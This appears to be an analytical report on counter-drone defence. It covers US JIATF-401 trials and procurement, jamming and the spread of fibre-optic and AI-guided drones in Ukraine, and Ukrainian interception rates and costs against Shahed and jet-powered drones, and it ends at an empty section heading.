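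Cost per shot can also be misleading. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads JIATF-401, is sceptical of the measure and gave the example of a system that costs $6 million to buy. Excluding crews and repairs, such a system would cost $60,000 per drone if it stopped 100 drones in its lifetime and $1,000 per drone if it stopped 6,000. On an American base where a few drones appear each month, the laser would be an expensive way to stop them.

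A pilot programme that Congress ordered is meant to find out the real costs. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*, reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon chose three lasers (AeroVironment's Palletized High-Energy Laser, Kord's Firefly and Boeing's Compact Laser Weapon System) and one microwave weapon, Leonidas. Service members, rather than the makers' technicians, will run them for a year. In May the task force named five bases, in Arizona, Texas, Washington, North Dakota and Missouri, but in August Ross gave reporters a different list of four. The October announcement did not give the number of weapons or their cost.

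### What China has shown

Chinese forces have the same kinds of weapon. At its military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed counter-drone vehicles armed with missiles and guns, as well as high-energy lasers and high-power microwave weapons. State media called the combination an "iron triangle". The parade also included the LY-1, a larger laser for warships. Chinese companies export some counter-drone weapons, such as the Silent Hunter laser, which Saudi Arabia bought.

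A parade shows that the vehicles exist and probably that the PLA wants them, but not how many units have them in late 2026 or how many drones one vehicle can stop. Chinese companies advertise power and range but seldom publish how many drones they launched in a trial, under what conditions, and how many got through. The published test results are therefore almost entirely American and can't show which country has the better defences.

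### JIATF-401 and the Falcon Peak trials

In August 2025, as drone sightings over American bases were rising, the Pentagon set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to counter small drones. Northern Command counted about 230 sightings in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the following year. Its commander, General Gregory Guillot, did not know whether the increase came from more drones or from more sensors to detect them.

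At first the task force could not tell which equipment worked. The armed services and other Pentagon bodies ran 67 counter-drone tests between September and December 2025, but Ross told Defense One that nobody could compare systems tested at different venues (*The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida*, 2026). In March 2026 the task force published common test standards, which testers first applied that spring at Project Flytrap 5.0, an Army exercise in Lithuania.

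In January 2026 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General sent *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) to the defence secretary, the heads of the services and JIATF-401. According to Siskind, its inspectors had visited ten installations where drone incursions had occurred.

JIATF-401 has spent quickly since then. Ross said in April that it had committed over $600 million in six weeks. According to the War Department, more than $20 million of equipment reached the Mexican border in four months, including 13 sensors and seven systems for stopping drones. The task force also opened an online marketplace where federal agencies can buy counter-drone equipment, but the first four purchases totaled only $13 million (Scher, 2026, *Counter-UAS Marketplace Streamlines Acquisition, First Purchases Total $13 Million*). At the task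 force's first anniversary, Ross said he was not declaring victory (Vincent, 2026, *America’s counter-drone task force still has ‘a ton of work to do’*).

Falcon Peak is the best-documented series of American trials. In September 2025 Northern Command ran hundreds of scenarios over several days on the Florida coast. Some involved several drones at once, or drones that navigated internally and gave off no signal. Guillot saw significant improvement over the previous year in detecting, tracking and defeating drones. Mayes said the defenders "were successful in some, not successful in others".

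The fourth trial, at Yuma in September 2026, lasted about a month and had separate lanes for interceptor drones, shotgun-type weapons and sensors. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that at least 20 vendors took part, with 15 to 30 opportunities to intercept. All of them had to feed their data into Lattice, Anduril's command software, which JIATF-401 had already chosen for counter-drone work under an $87 million contract. This requirement tests whether equipment from different makers works together, and it also makes one competitor's product the standard for the others.

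With so few attempts, the results would be imprecise even on a perfectly realistic test range. A company that stopped 18 of 20 drones could have a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent, and one that stopped 30 of 30 could still miss nearly one in ten over a longer run.

JIATF-401 put the data into a "tech arsenal", a database that AI agents search to compare systems the military tested at different times. In *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026), Ross said he could ask for every radar tested in the last ten years that can sense Group 1 and 2 drones at one to four kilometres and costs no more than $15,000, ranked by performance. Such a ranking is less reliable than it looks, because the common standards date only from March 2026 and most of those ten years of tests came before them. Ross acknowledged that the tool is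 only as good as its data. He promised to buy some of the equipment from Falcon Peak in "days, not weeks".

Safety and radio-frequency approvals have also caused delays. In a directive that the Pentagon released on 2 October 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. He also wanted a single approval process that would clear tested systems for military networks in days or weeks instead of months, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The directive may speed up purchases, but it also leaves less time to check whether a promising trial result was due to luck.

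### Harder tests, and why ranges flatter the defence

Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* describes a trial in which eight systems faced up to 50 drones of different types attacking at once from several directions. In April 2025 the Pentagon's previous counter-drone office spent nearly three weeks testing nine systems in a contested environment, and officials concluded that no single solution would suffice in most cases. JIATF-401 reached a similar conclusion in its July 2026 handbook, based on an exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Jammers could have limited range, nets struggled to catch drones, and rifles had trouble hitting them at night, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*.

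The most realistic American test was probably Operation Clear Horizon at Eglin in September 2025. Soldiers from the Army's 10th Special Forces Group, who brought lessons from Ukraine, attacked an airfield that counter-drone troops had trained for only a week to defend. They flew commercial drones, frequency-hopping drones and drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. Pilots in Colorado controlled others over the mobile phone network. Defense One's account does not include an interception rate. Ross said the exercise showed the need to combine data from scattered sensors, pay more attention to long-range drones, and develop cheaper interceptors for small ones.

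Most range tests are easier than combat. The crew knows roughly when the drones will come and from where, and a company can tune its software to the targets beforehand. The attackers follow a script and don't adapt as a real enemy would, for example by attacking in fog after losing drones to a laser. The manufacturer's engineers often operate the equipment or stand beside it.

The people who announce test results have an interest in reporting success. Scher (2026), spokesman for the counter-drone task force JIATF 401, describes a two-day test at Yuma of Sky Valor, a long-range system that stops drones without physical force. He calls the test "rigorous" and successful but gives no figures for drones flown or stopped. After a five-day trial against a coordinated drone attack, U.S. Africa Command reported that its system tracked the drones and reacted faster than before, but it released no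 confirmed intercept count (DroneXL, 2026).

Four prototypes of the Army's first laser-armed Stryker, with 50-kilowatt lasers, had passed the contractor's and the government's acceptance tests by September 2023. The Army sent them overseas in February 2024 and had them all back by November, but Inside Unmanned Systems reports that their combat trial went badly. By July 2025 the Army was no longer pursuing the vehicle as a regular programme, according to *Directed Energy Maneuver-Short Range Air Defense (DE M-SHORAD)*, an entry by the Pentagon's operational testers, DOT&E. The testers then cancelled their planned fielding report, so the public has no official account of how the lasers performed.

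Tests can also understate how well a defence works. Jamming disrupts aircraft and phone networks, so the military can test it only in very particular circumstances, and a jammer might perform better in a war than on a restricted range. The Pentagon's testers want more open-air space to test electronic warfare, unmanned systems and directed energy, and ranges that imitate enemy tactics.

Ross has partly stopped relying on test ranges. When his team looked for promising equipment in early 2026, it went to Ukraine and used performance data from the war there instead of the Pentagon's own tests. The data reflect combat against an enemy who adapts, but they come from Ukrainian crews with years of practice, and American crews may not do as well with the same equipment.

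## Jamming in Ukraine and the shift to drones that guide themselves

Jamming is the cheapest way to stop a drone that a person flies by radio, and Russia and Ukraine both use it on a scale that no test range could reproduce. According to *The Uninhabited War in Ukraine* (2026), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), Ukraine is arguably the most contested electromagnetic environment in the world. Both armies have responded with drones that depend less on radio. Some steer themselves, while others replace the radio link with a cable.

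### What jamming does to a drone

Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, which favours a jammer close to the target. Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 200 metres from a jammer. The pilot is 50 times as far away, so at equal power the pilot's signal arrives 50 × 50 = 2,500 times weaker than the jammer's. The imbalance grows as the drone approaches the target, and the drone can lose its link seconds before it would have hit.

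According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), Russian units use portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, and bigger ones with their own generators to disrupt much larger areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukraine's own drones.

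Satellite navigation is even easier to disrupt, because the signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and are faint when they arrive. A pilot who steers by camera can manage without satellite navigation, but a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres to set coordinates needs some way to determine its position. IISS reports that GPS is often effectively unavailable near the front. The version of the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb that the United States first sent to Ukraine relied on GPS and proved largely ineffective there.

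### Better radios, antennas and maps

The early figures on jamming are out of date, since both sides have changed their equipment several times. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. RUSI also found at least one major Russian electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front. Over two months in late 2024, 45 percent of Russia's long-range drones were "lost" to Ukrainian electronic warfare, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*.

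Drone makers first tried to make the radio link harder to jam. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes a move from analogue video to digital links that hop between frequencies. Anyone who tuned a receiver to an analogue drone's frequency could watch its video and see what it was about to hit. Drones also came to use a much wider range of frequencies between 2024 and 2025, which forced defenders to buy more jammers, but the jammers along the front still do not cover the whole range.

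These improvements quickly become outdated. In 2024 RUSI's *Mass Precision Strike* estimated that a drone's software, sensors and radios needed an update after six to 12 weeks. By 2026, according to IISS, new tactics and technical fixes often appeared within days. Software updates can extend a drone's life until its hardware reaches its limits, after which the army must replace the model.

The contest over satellite navigation followed a similar course. Russia fitted its Shahed-type drones with antennas that detect the direction of interference and filter it out. Ukraine made some progress against these antennas, and some Shaheds lost their signal or turned back into Russia. Russia then began fitting Chinese antennas with 16 receiving elements instead of four.

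Another solution is to navigate without satellite signals. The drone compares the roads, rivers and contours in its camera image with stored satellite pictures to work out its position, as Ukraine's defence ministry explained in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Cruise missiles have navigated in a similar way for decades, and cheap drones can now do so too. The method is less reliable when the terrain has changed or the drone flies low.

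### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture, so there is no radio link to jam, and the drone needs no AI. Such drones appeared sporadically in 2022 and came into active use in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?*, and a Russian model called Prince Vandal appeared that August.

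FPRI's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes how Ukraine usually innovates first while Russia copies and scales up, but The Kyiv Independent credits Russia with going first on fibre-optic drones. Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and withdrew in March 2025. The Atlantic Council concluded that fibre-optic drones had helped make Ukraine's presence there increasingly unsustainable.

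Ukraine then bought fiber-optic drones in bulk. Its armed forces received 374,000 through state contracts in 2025 and about 344,000 in less than four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). But in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), an officer in the Khartiia brigade of the National Guard said that direct state supply met at most about a third of his unit's demand. Prince Vandal's manufacturer claims that Russia makes up to 50,000 fiber-optic drones a month.

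Estimates of the share of drones that use cable vary widely. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that it rose from about a fifth to 70 percent in Ukraine's National Guard. In Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber-optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026), a Ukrainian drone operator put the share at 90 percent for Russian attacks in his part of Kharkiv region. But StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* gives only 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia. The first two figures cover one service and one stretch of front, which may well differ from the average. The Ukrainian state delivered roughly 86,000 cable drones a month in early 2026, and Molloy puts Ukrainian use of all drones at more than 200,000 a month in 2025. If total use stayed at 200,000, cable drones would make up about 40 percent, closer to StrategyPage's estimate for Ukraine than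 to Vivdych's.

In CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*, Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that the spool of cable makes a drone larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to shoot down. Ukrainian crews complained about its limited range and long preparation time. The operator in Kharkiv said that Russian cables had since grown from 20 or 30 kilometres in 2025 to 50 kilometres in 2026. Sharp rises in component prices also put some Ukrainian contracts at risk.

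### How pixel lock works

Machine-vision guidance lets a drone continue to its target after it loses its link to the operator. Grossman and Goldman note that expensive weapons have had the basic technique, "pixel lock", since the 1970s. It has since become cheap. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module, a camera and a small computer, cost $50 to $100.

The software stores the patch of the image that shows the target, finds it again in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. In The Fourth Law's version, the pilot spots the target in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch. The software then draws a box around the target. One program tracks the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the outline as the target moves.

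The pilot has to lock on to the target before the drone flies into the jamming. Early target recognition worked at about 300 metres, roughly the edge of a portable jammer's reach. By early 2025 it worked at about 1 kilometre on average in combat and at 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A drone that locks on at 1 kilometre and flies at 25 metres per second has to track the target for 40 seconds. Many attacks probably need less time, since *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes machine vision as covering the final several hundred metres.

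A basic tracker cannot choose a target, because it matches pixels without identifying what they show. If the pilot locks on to an inflatable tank, the drone will hit it. To choose a target, a drone needs automatic target recognition, software trained to detect objects and sort them into classes such as trucks and artillery. Some Ukrainian modules have this software, but a person normally still approves the target.

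A tracker can also lose a target that the pilot chose correctly. If smoke or trees hide the vehicle, the best remaining match may be a bush. The target also looks bigger as the drone approaches, so the software has to update its stored image of it, and each update may include some of the background. The tracker could also mix up two similar trucks driving side by side. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make recognition harder.

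A drone that successfully tracks its target may still fail to destroy it. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, gets a drone to a tank but does not guarantee a hit on the tank's weakest part, although the pilot can make small corrections if the link still works.

It is less clear how well AI handles decoys. CSIS writes in its summary that the software counters decoys and camouflage, but later lists both among the most pressing problems for target recognition. Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models on new battlefield images, which suggests the problem is not solved. A later section covers laboratory attacks on vision models, which test this weakness more directly.

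### How much machine vision improves the hit rate

The best-known figures come from interviews and claims, not from controlled trials.

In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units hit their targets with 30 to 50 percent of their first-person-view drones, and that new pilots hit with as few as 10 percent. The official mainly blamed jamming and predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80 percent, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. In March 2025 CSIS estimated that AI raises the rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment.

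The same month, Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) summarised an article by the journalist David Hambling in which developers claimed 80 percent, but the commander of a National Guard drone unit described mixed results in field tests. Seven months later Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, wrote that AI had already raised hit rates from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. The Ukrainian official had given the same numbers in 2024, when 80 percent was only a forecast.

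| Source | Hit rate without AI | Hit rate with AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor, 2024 | 30–50%; new pilots as low as 10% | About 80% | An official's estimate and forecast |
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers |
| Euromaidan Press, March 2025 | Jamming stops at least half | 80% | Developers' claim; a unit commander reports mixed results |
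| Kirichenko, October 2025 | 30–50% | About 80% | Same figures as the 2024 forecast |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the pilot. Raising the success rate from 15 to 75 percent is a fivefold improvement, although CSIS describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent on their own, so for them 75 percent would be an improvement of only 1.5 to 2.5 times.

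Jamming alone probably cannot explain the larger gain. If it stops half of all drones, complete immunity to jamming would at most double the hit rate, from 15 to 30 percent. For immunity alone to raise the rate to 75 percent, jamming would have to have been stopping 80 percent of drones. The rest of the gain would have to come from reducing the other problems that CSIS lists, which include pilot error, signal delays of two to three seconds, hills that block the radio signal and moving targets. Machine vision helps with all of these, and a new operator can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

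Measuring how much the software helps would require comparing similar crews attacking similar targets with and without it. Individual cases can at least show that it sometimes matters. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described a strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Without the extra guidance, he said, "we simply could not hit it".

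### The state of play in late 2026

There is no good public count of how many drones use machine vision. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. The share must be much higher now. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use to 2025 on small quadcopters and to 2026 on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones. From spring 2026 the middle-strike drones attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 kilometres) from the front. But Ukraine makes only tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, against millions of quadcopters, so even if every middle-strike drone used AI, they would be no more than a couple of percent of production.

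Humans still do most of the flying. Pilots fly by hand until the last stretch, according to the Norwegian article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing AI drones into existence in Ukraine") (Valle, 2026). In September, the Ukrainian news report *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS or a constant link") (UNN, 2026) concluded that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, nevertheless sees a risk that AI will be leading battlefield decisions by 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

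Russia has gone further towards letting machines choose targets. In May 2025, according to ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, it announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has picked. A Shahed with a camera and an AI module appeared in combat in June 2025, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. The V2U, which Ukraine's Arms Monitor traces to February 2025, can fly and attack with no link to an operator. Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* reported that analysts who took apart crashed V2Us found many Chinese, Japanese and American components.

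Frontliner says the V2U can coordinate attacks across dozens of drones, but IISS is more cautious. In one incident, several V2Us circled together before attacking, and their debris had brightly coloured wing markings that may have helped them recognise one another. Such behaviour would be rudimentary coordination at most.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. An analysis of the debris found that the drone had chosen its target with an AI system, according to *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop development"), LB.ua's 2026 interview with a manager at The Fourth Law. Wreckage can show that a drone carried such software, but it is harder to tell whether a pilot was also watching.

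Much of the drone fleet remains vulnerable to jamming. An ordinary radio-controlled drone can be jammed throughout its flight, and one with pixel lock can be jammed until the pilot locks on. Long-range drones without visual navigation still need satellite signals. Both sides have used some drones that connect through the enemy country's mobile phone network, and these depend on that network staying up.

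Satellite internet avoids local jamming but leaves drones dependent on a supplier that can cut the link. Ukraine has mounted Starlink terminals on heavy bomber drones such as the Nemesis, so their range depends on the battery rather than the pilot's radio, and its naval drones also rely on satellite links. Russia has tried Starlink on at least one Shahed. In October 2026, restrictions on American satellite services exposed Ukraine's reliance on them while it was racing to develop cheaper interceptor drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026).

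### Does jamming reward autonomy?

The main inference from Ukraine is that jamming the link between drones and their pilots gives armies a reason to buy more drones that can finish an attack on their own, because these succeed more often under heavy jamming. If this is right, a successful defence against remotely piloted drones helps to produce drones that are harder to defend against.

Jamming became the main complaint of Ukrainian pilots in 2024, and machine-vision guidance spread in 2025, which is consistent with jamming having caused the shift. People involved also give jamming as the reason. Molloy found that both sides had added autonomous guidance to their small drones in response to electronic warfare.

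But Molloy also names fibre-optic cable as a response to the same problem, and cable seems to have been more popular at short range. Ukraine's forces received 374,000 cable drones through state contracts in 2025, the year after the country's first purchase of 10,000 AI-enhanced drones. The share of cable drones in the National Guard rose from 20 to 70 percent by September 2026, although cheap guidance modules had been in use for well over a year by then. Its crews preferred a drone that a human flies all the way to the target. So jamming gives an advantage to any drone that doesn't need a radio link, whether or not it uses AI.

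Distance determines whether armies use cable or AI guidance. A 50-kilometre cable cannot reach a convoy 200 kilometres behind the front, and AI guidance spread in 2026 for strikes at that distance. In early 2025 operators still flew the long-range Lyutyi drone, which Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, mostly by hand in its final approach. By June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach. Cable drones have also had price and supply problems, which gives armies some reason to use AI at short range as well.

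How much autonomy a drone needs also depends on the area that jamming covers. If a jammer covers only 300 metres around a tank, the drone needs to guide itself only for the last few seconds, and a human can still choose the target. If jamming covers the whole area, the link may fail before the pilot has found anything to lock on to, and the drone then has to find its own target or miss. Better wide-area jamming therefore strengthens the case for drones like the V2U.

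Ukraine has another reason to build drones that guide themselves: its army is outnumbered and wants to replace soldiers with machines wherever it can. The Fourth Law plans to automate the final approach first, then bombing, navigation, take-off and landing, and only some of these steps would help against jamming. Even without Russian jamming, Ukraine would probably be building such drones, though perhaps more slowly. There is no comparable war without jamming, so the size of the difference is unknown.

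### How far this applies to the Pacific

Molloy sees the pace of drone development in Ukraine as a lasting change with implications for defence planning worldwide, while IISS warns against treating the war as a precedent. Small drones multiplied after the front had become static. Neither side controls the air, so both use drones for strikes that aircraft might otherwise carry out. Israel, by contrast, used small drones in 2025 to suppress Iranian air defences and clear the way for its aircraft. The United States and China have large air forces, so they would have more alternatives to small drones than Ukraine does.

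Taiwan's geography is also very different from Ukraine's. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so even the longest drone cables now used in Ukraine would not reach halfway across. In May 2026 US Marines practised with first-person-view drones on Okinawa, roughly 600 kilometres from Taiwan. Such drones could help defend a beach or a harbour, but someone would first have to bring them there.

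Without a control cable, drones lose their main protection against jamming that doesn't rely on AI, so the case for autonomy is probably stronger over the sea than in eastern Ukraine. Ships also move while a drone is in flight, so coordinates set before launch go out of date, and the drone needs either a link or its own way to find the ship. But open water has no roads or rivers to match against a stored map, which makes visual navigation much harder.

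Drones that can cross such distances are also larger, with room for better radios. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once. The company told CSIS that the drone passed, and the V-BAT later flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike. It carried software that estimates its position without GPS, but it also sent the battery's coordinates back over a working link. A large drone with a link that survives jamming has less need to choose its own targets, so the pressure towards full autonomy in the Pacific would be greatest on drones too cheap to carry such a link.

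## Shooting drones down in Ukraine and the Middle East

A defender can still destroy a drone in flight even if it needs neither a radio link nor a satellite signal. Ukraine has destroyed more drones this way than any other country. Its air force reports nearly every day how many long-range drones Russia launched and how many were stopped, so there is a long public record.

Most of these drones are Shaheds, which Russia builds under the name Geran. The ordinary model, the Geran-2, has a propeller and a top speed of about 185 kilometres an hour. Russia launches it alongside the Gerbera, a cheaper imitation, and the Parodiya, a decoy used mainly to draw fire.

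### Interception rates from 2025 to July 2026

The most regular data on interceptions come from the Ukraine Air War Monitor, a monthly newsletter that the analyst Marcus Welsch compiles largely from air force reports. It counts long-range drones aimed at cities and civilian targets. Unmanned Airspace, quoting the newsletter's review of the year, reported that the interception rate fell from 98 percent in February 2025 to 80 percent in October. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that publishes the newsletter, called October's rate the worst since the beginning of 2024.

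| Month | Drones launched | Share stopped | Leakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 5,635 | 87% | about 730 |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | 1,077 |
| November 2025 | about 5,500 | 84% | 884 |
| December 2025 | – | 81% | – |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | 87% | about 660 |
| March 2026 | – | 90% | – |
| April 2026 | – | 89% | – |
| May 2026 | about 7,500 | 91.5% | 634 |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | 571 |
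| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | about 640 |

The numbers marked "about" follow from the others in the same row.

Changes to the Shahed help explain why Ukraine's air defences did poorly in autumn 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* points to better antennas that resisted Ukrainian jamming, and to cameras and modems that let operators steer drones around the defences in flight. Many of the targets were also close to the front or the border, so the drones had less distance to cover. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) estimated that 15 to 20 percent of Shaheds hit something and described an "adaptation race".

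Ukraine then pulled ahead, in large part because of interceptor drones, which are mostly converted hobby aircraft that a pilot steers into the target through an onboard camera. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, an analysis for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, report that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 percent between February and March 2026, and that by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. Russia launched about 40 percent more drones in May 2026 than in October 2025, but about 40 percent fewer got through.

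Ukraine stopped a larger share of drones in the largest attacks than in lighter ones spread over several regions. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, found that Ukraine stopped 93 to 96 percent of drones during the biggest strikes of June and early July, which fell mainly on Kyiv, compared with a monthly average of 90.1 percent. This is probably because Kyiv has the densest defences in the country, so the national average hides large differences between the capital and towns with a few gun crews.

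### What it costs to stop a Shahed

United24 Media reports that interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and quotes President Zelenskyy's figure of a 68 percent average success rate. At that rate, each kill takes an average of 1.47 interceptors, which cost about $4,400 to $7,400.

The price of a Shahed is less certain. United24 Media says one can cost more than $100,000, while other widely quoted estimates run from about $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot interceptor, the American missile that Ukraine relies on against ballistic missiles, costs roughly $4 million.

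| Defence | Cost per kill | Cost-exchange ratio if a Shahed costs $20,000 | Ratio if it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | $4,400–7,400 | 0.22–0.37 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Patriot, one missile per kill | about $4 million | 200 | 40 |

Estimates of the Shahed's price differ by a factor of five, but at any of these prices an interceptor drone costs less than a Shahed, and a Patriot missile costs at least 40 times as much as a Shahed. Crews often fire two Patriots at one target, which would double the cost of using Patriots.

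The 68 percent figure is more doubtful than the prices. It comes from a head of state whose country wants to export these weapons and attract money to build them, and it is unclear whether it includes launches in which the pilot never found the target. But at $5,000 an interceptor, the defender still spends less than the attacker does on a $20,000 drone as long as more than one launch in four succeeds.

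The calculation leaves out the cost of radars, vehicles, training and pay, and including it would make interceptors look worse. It also leaves out the value of what a drone that got through would destroy, which would make almost any defence look better.

A crew with a 68 percent success rate per launch can also stop about 90 percent of drones if it has time for a second attempt when the first misses. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the chance that both miss is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10 percent.

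### Jet-powered drones

Russia's newer drones leave defenders less time to respond. The Geran-4 and Geran-5 have jet engines and can reach about 500 and 600 kilometres an hour respectively, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). A Geran-2 takes about six and a half minutes to cross a defended zone 20 kilometres deep, while a Geran-4 takes less than two and a half. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour can catch a Geran-2 from behind, closing a one-kilometre gap in about half a minute. It cannot catch a Geran-4 that way, so the pilot has to meet the drone head-on or from the side and probably gets one pass.

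An officer at a state research institute told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian air defences recorded about 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025 (*Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, 2026). Harasym and colleagues count about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. An adviser to Zelenskyy said there were more than 2,500 in August and that Russia was launching them practically straight from the factory.

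| Period | Jets launched | Jets stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | over 2,500 | about 58% | – |
| September | 2,730 | 55% | – |
| October | about 4,000 | 66% | 89% |
| November, night attacks | 2,809 | 73% | 89% |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | 91% |
| Commander's estimate, 6 December | – | at least 80% | 95–100% |

The August rate is the 1,460 jets reported in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026) divided by the adviser's count. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives the two October rates and a total of 4,859 Shaheds destroyed out of 6,473. Those numbers are consistent only if about 4,000 of the Shaheds were jets. The November row is from Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks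 in Russia* (2026), which adds up the air force's daily reports.

In October, about 1,610 Shaheds got through, the most of any month in the record and 50% more than in October 2025. That count excludes any decoys that also got through.

In the last full week of November, most of the Russian drones that Ukraine failed to stop were jets. Russia launched about 1,910 drones that week, or 273 a day, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures reported in Центр журналистских расследований's *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (2026) ("This week air defence neutralised 83% of the Russian drones that attacked Ukraine"). Ukraine shot down 871 of 1,126 jets (77.4 percent) and stopped 91 percent of the rest. That left 255 jets and roughly 70 of the 785 or so other drones. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia’s jet Shaheds in a week*, arrives at the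 same two numbers.

About 325 drones got through that week, nearly twice the roughly 170 that would have if Ukraine had stopped 91 percent of all launches. Jet-powered drones accounted for the difference. They made up 59 percent of launches and 78 percent of the drones that got through. The General Staff's statement that five of every six drones failed to reach their targets is accurate, but it makes the week sound better than it was.

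At October's rates, Russia needed to launch about nine ordinary Shaheds to get one through, but only about three jets. Jets are therefore the cheaper way to hit a target if each costs less than about three times as much as an ordinary Shahed. Nobody outside Russia knows the actual cost ratio with any confidence. An engineer on a Ukrainian interceptor programme told the Kyiv Independent that jets are significantly more expensive to make, and a researcher who follows the campaign blamed their cost and complexity for the fall in total launches over the summer.

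Ukraine's success against propeller drones in spring 2026 more plausibly explains how quickly Russia moved production to jet-powered drones than why it began building them. In NV's *Russia ramps up jet-powered drone attacks on Kyiv*, Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat says Russia turned to jets because it saw that Ukraine was stopping around 90 percent of ordinary Shaheds. But Russia had decided to build jets before the interceptors had their best months. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, traces the first sightings of the Geran-4 to summer 2025 and its serial production to January 2026, when Ukraine had just come through months of stopping only 80 to 84 percent. By August, Ukraine's military intelligence estimated that the jets had overtaken the Geran-2 in output, at around 3,000 a month.

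### Why the figures are soft

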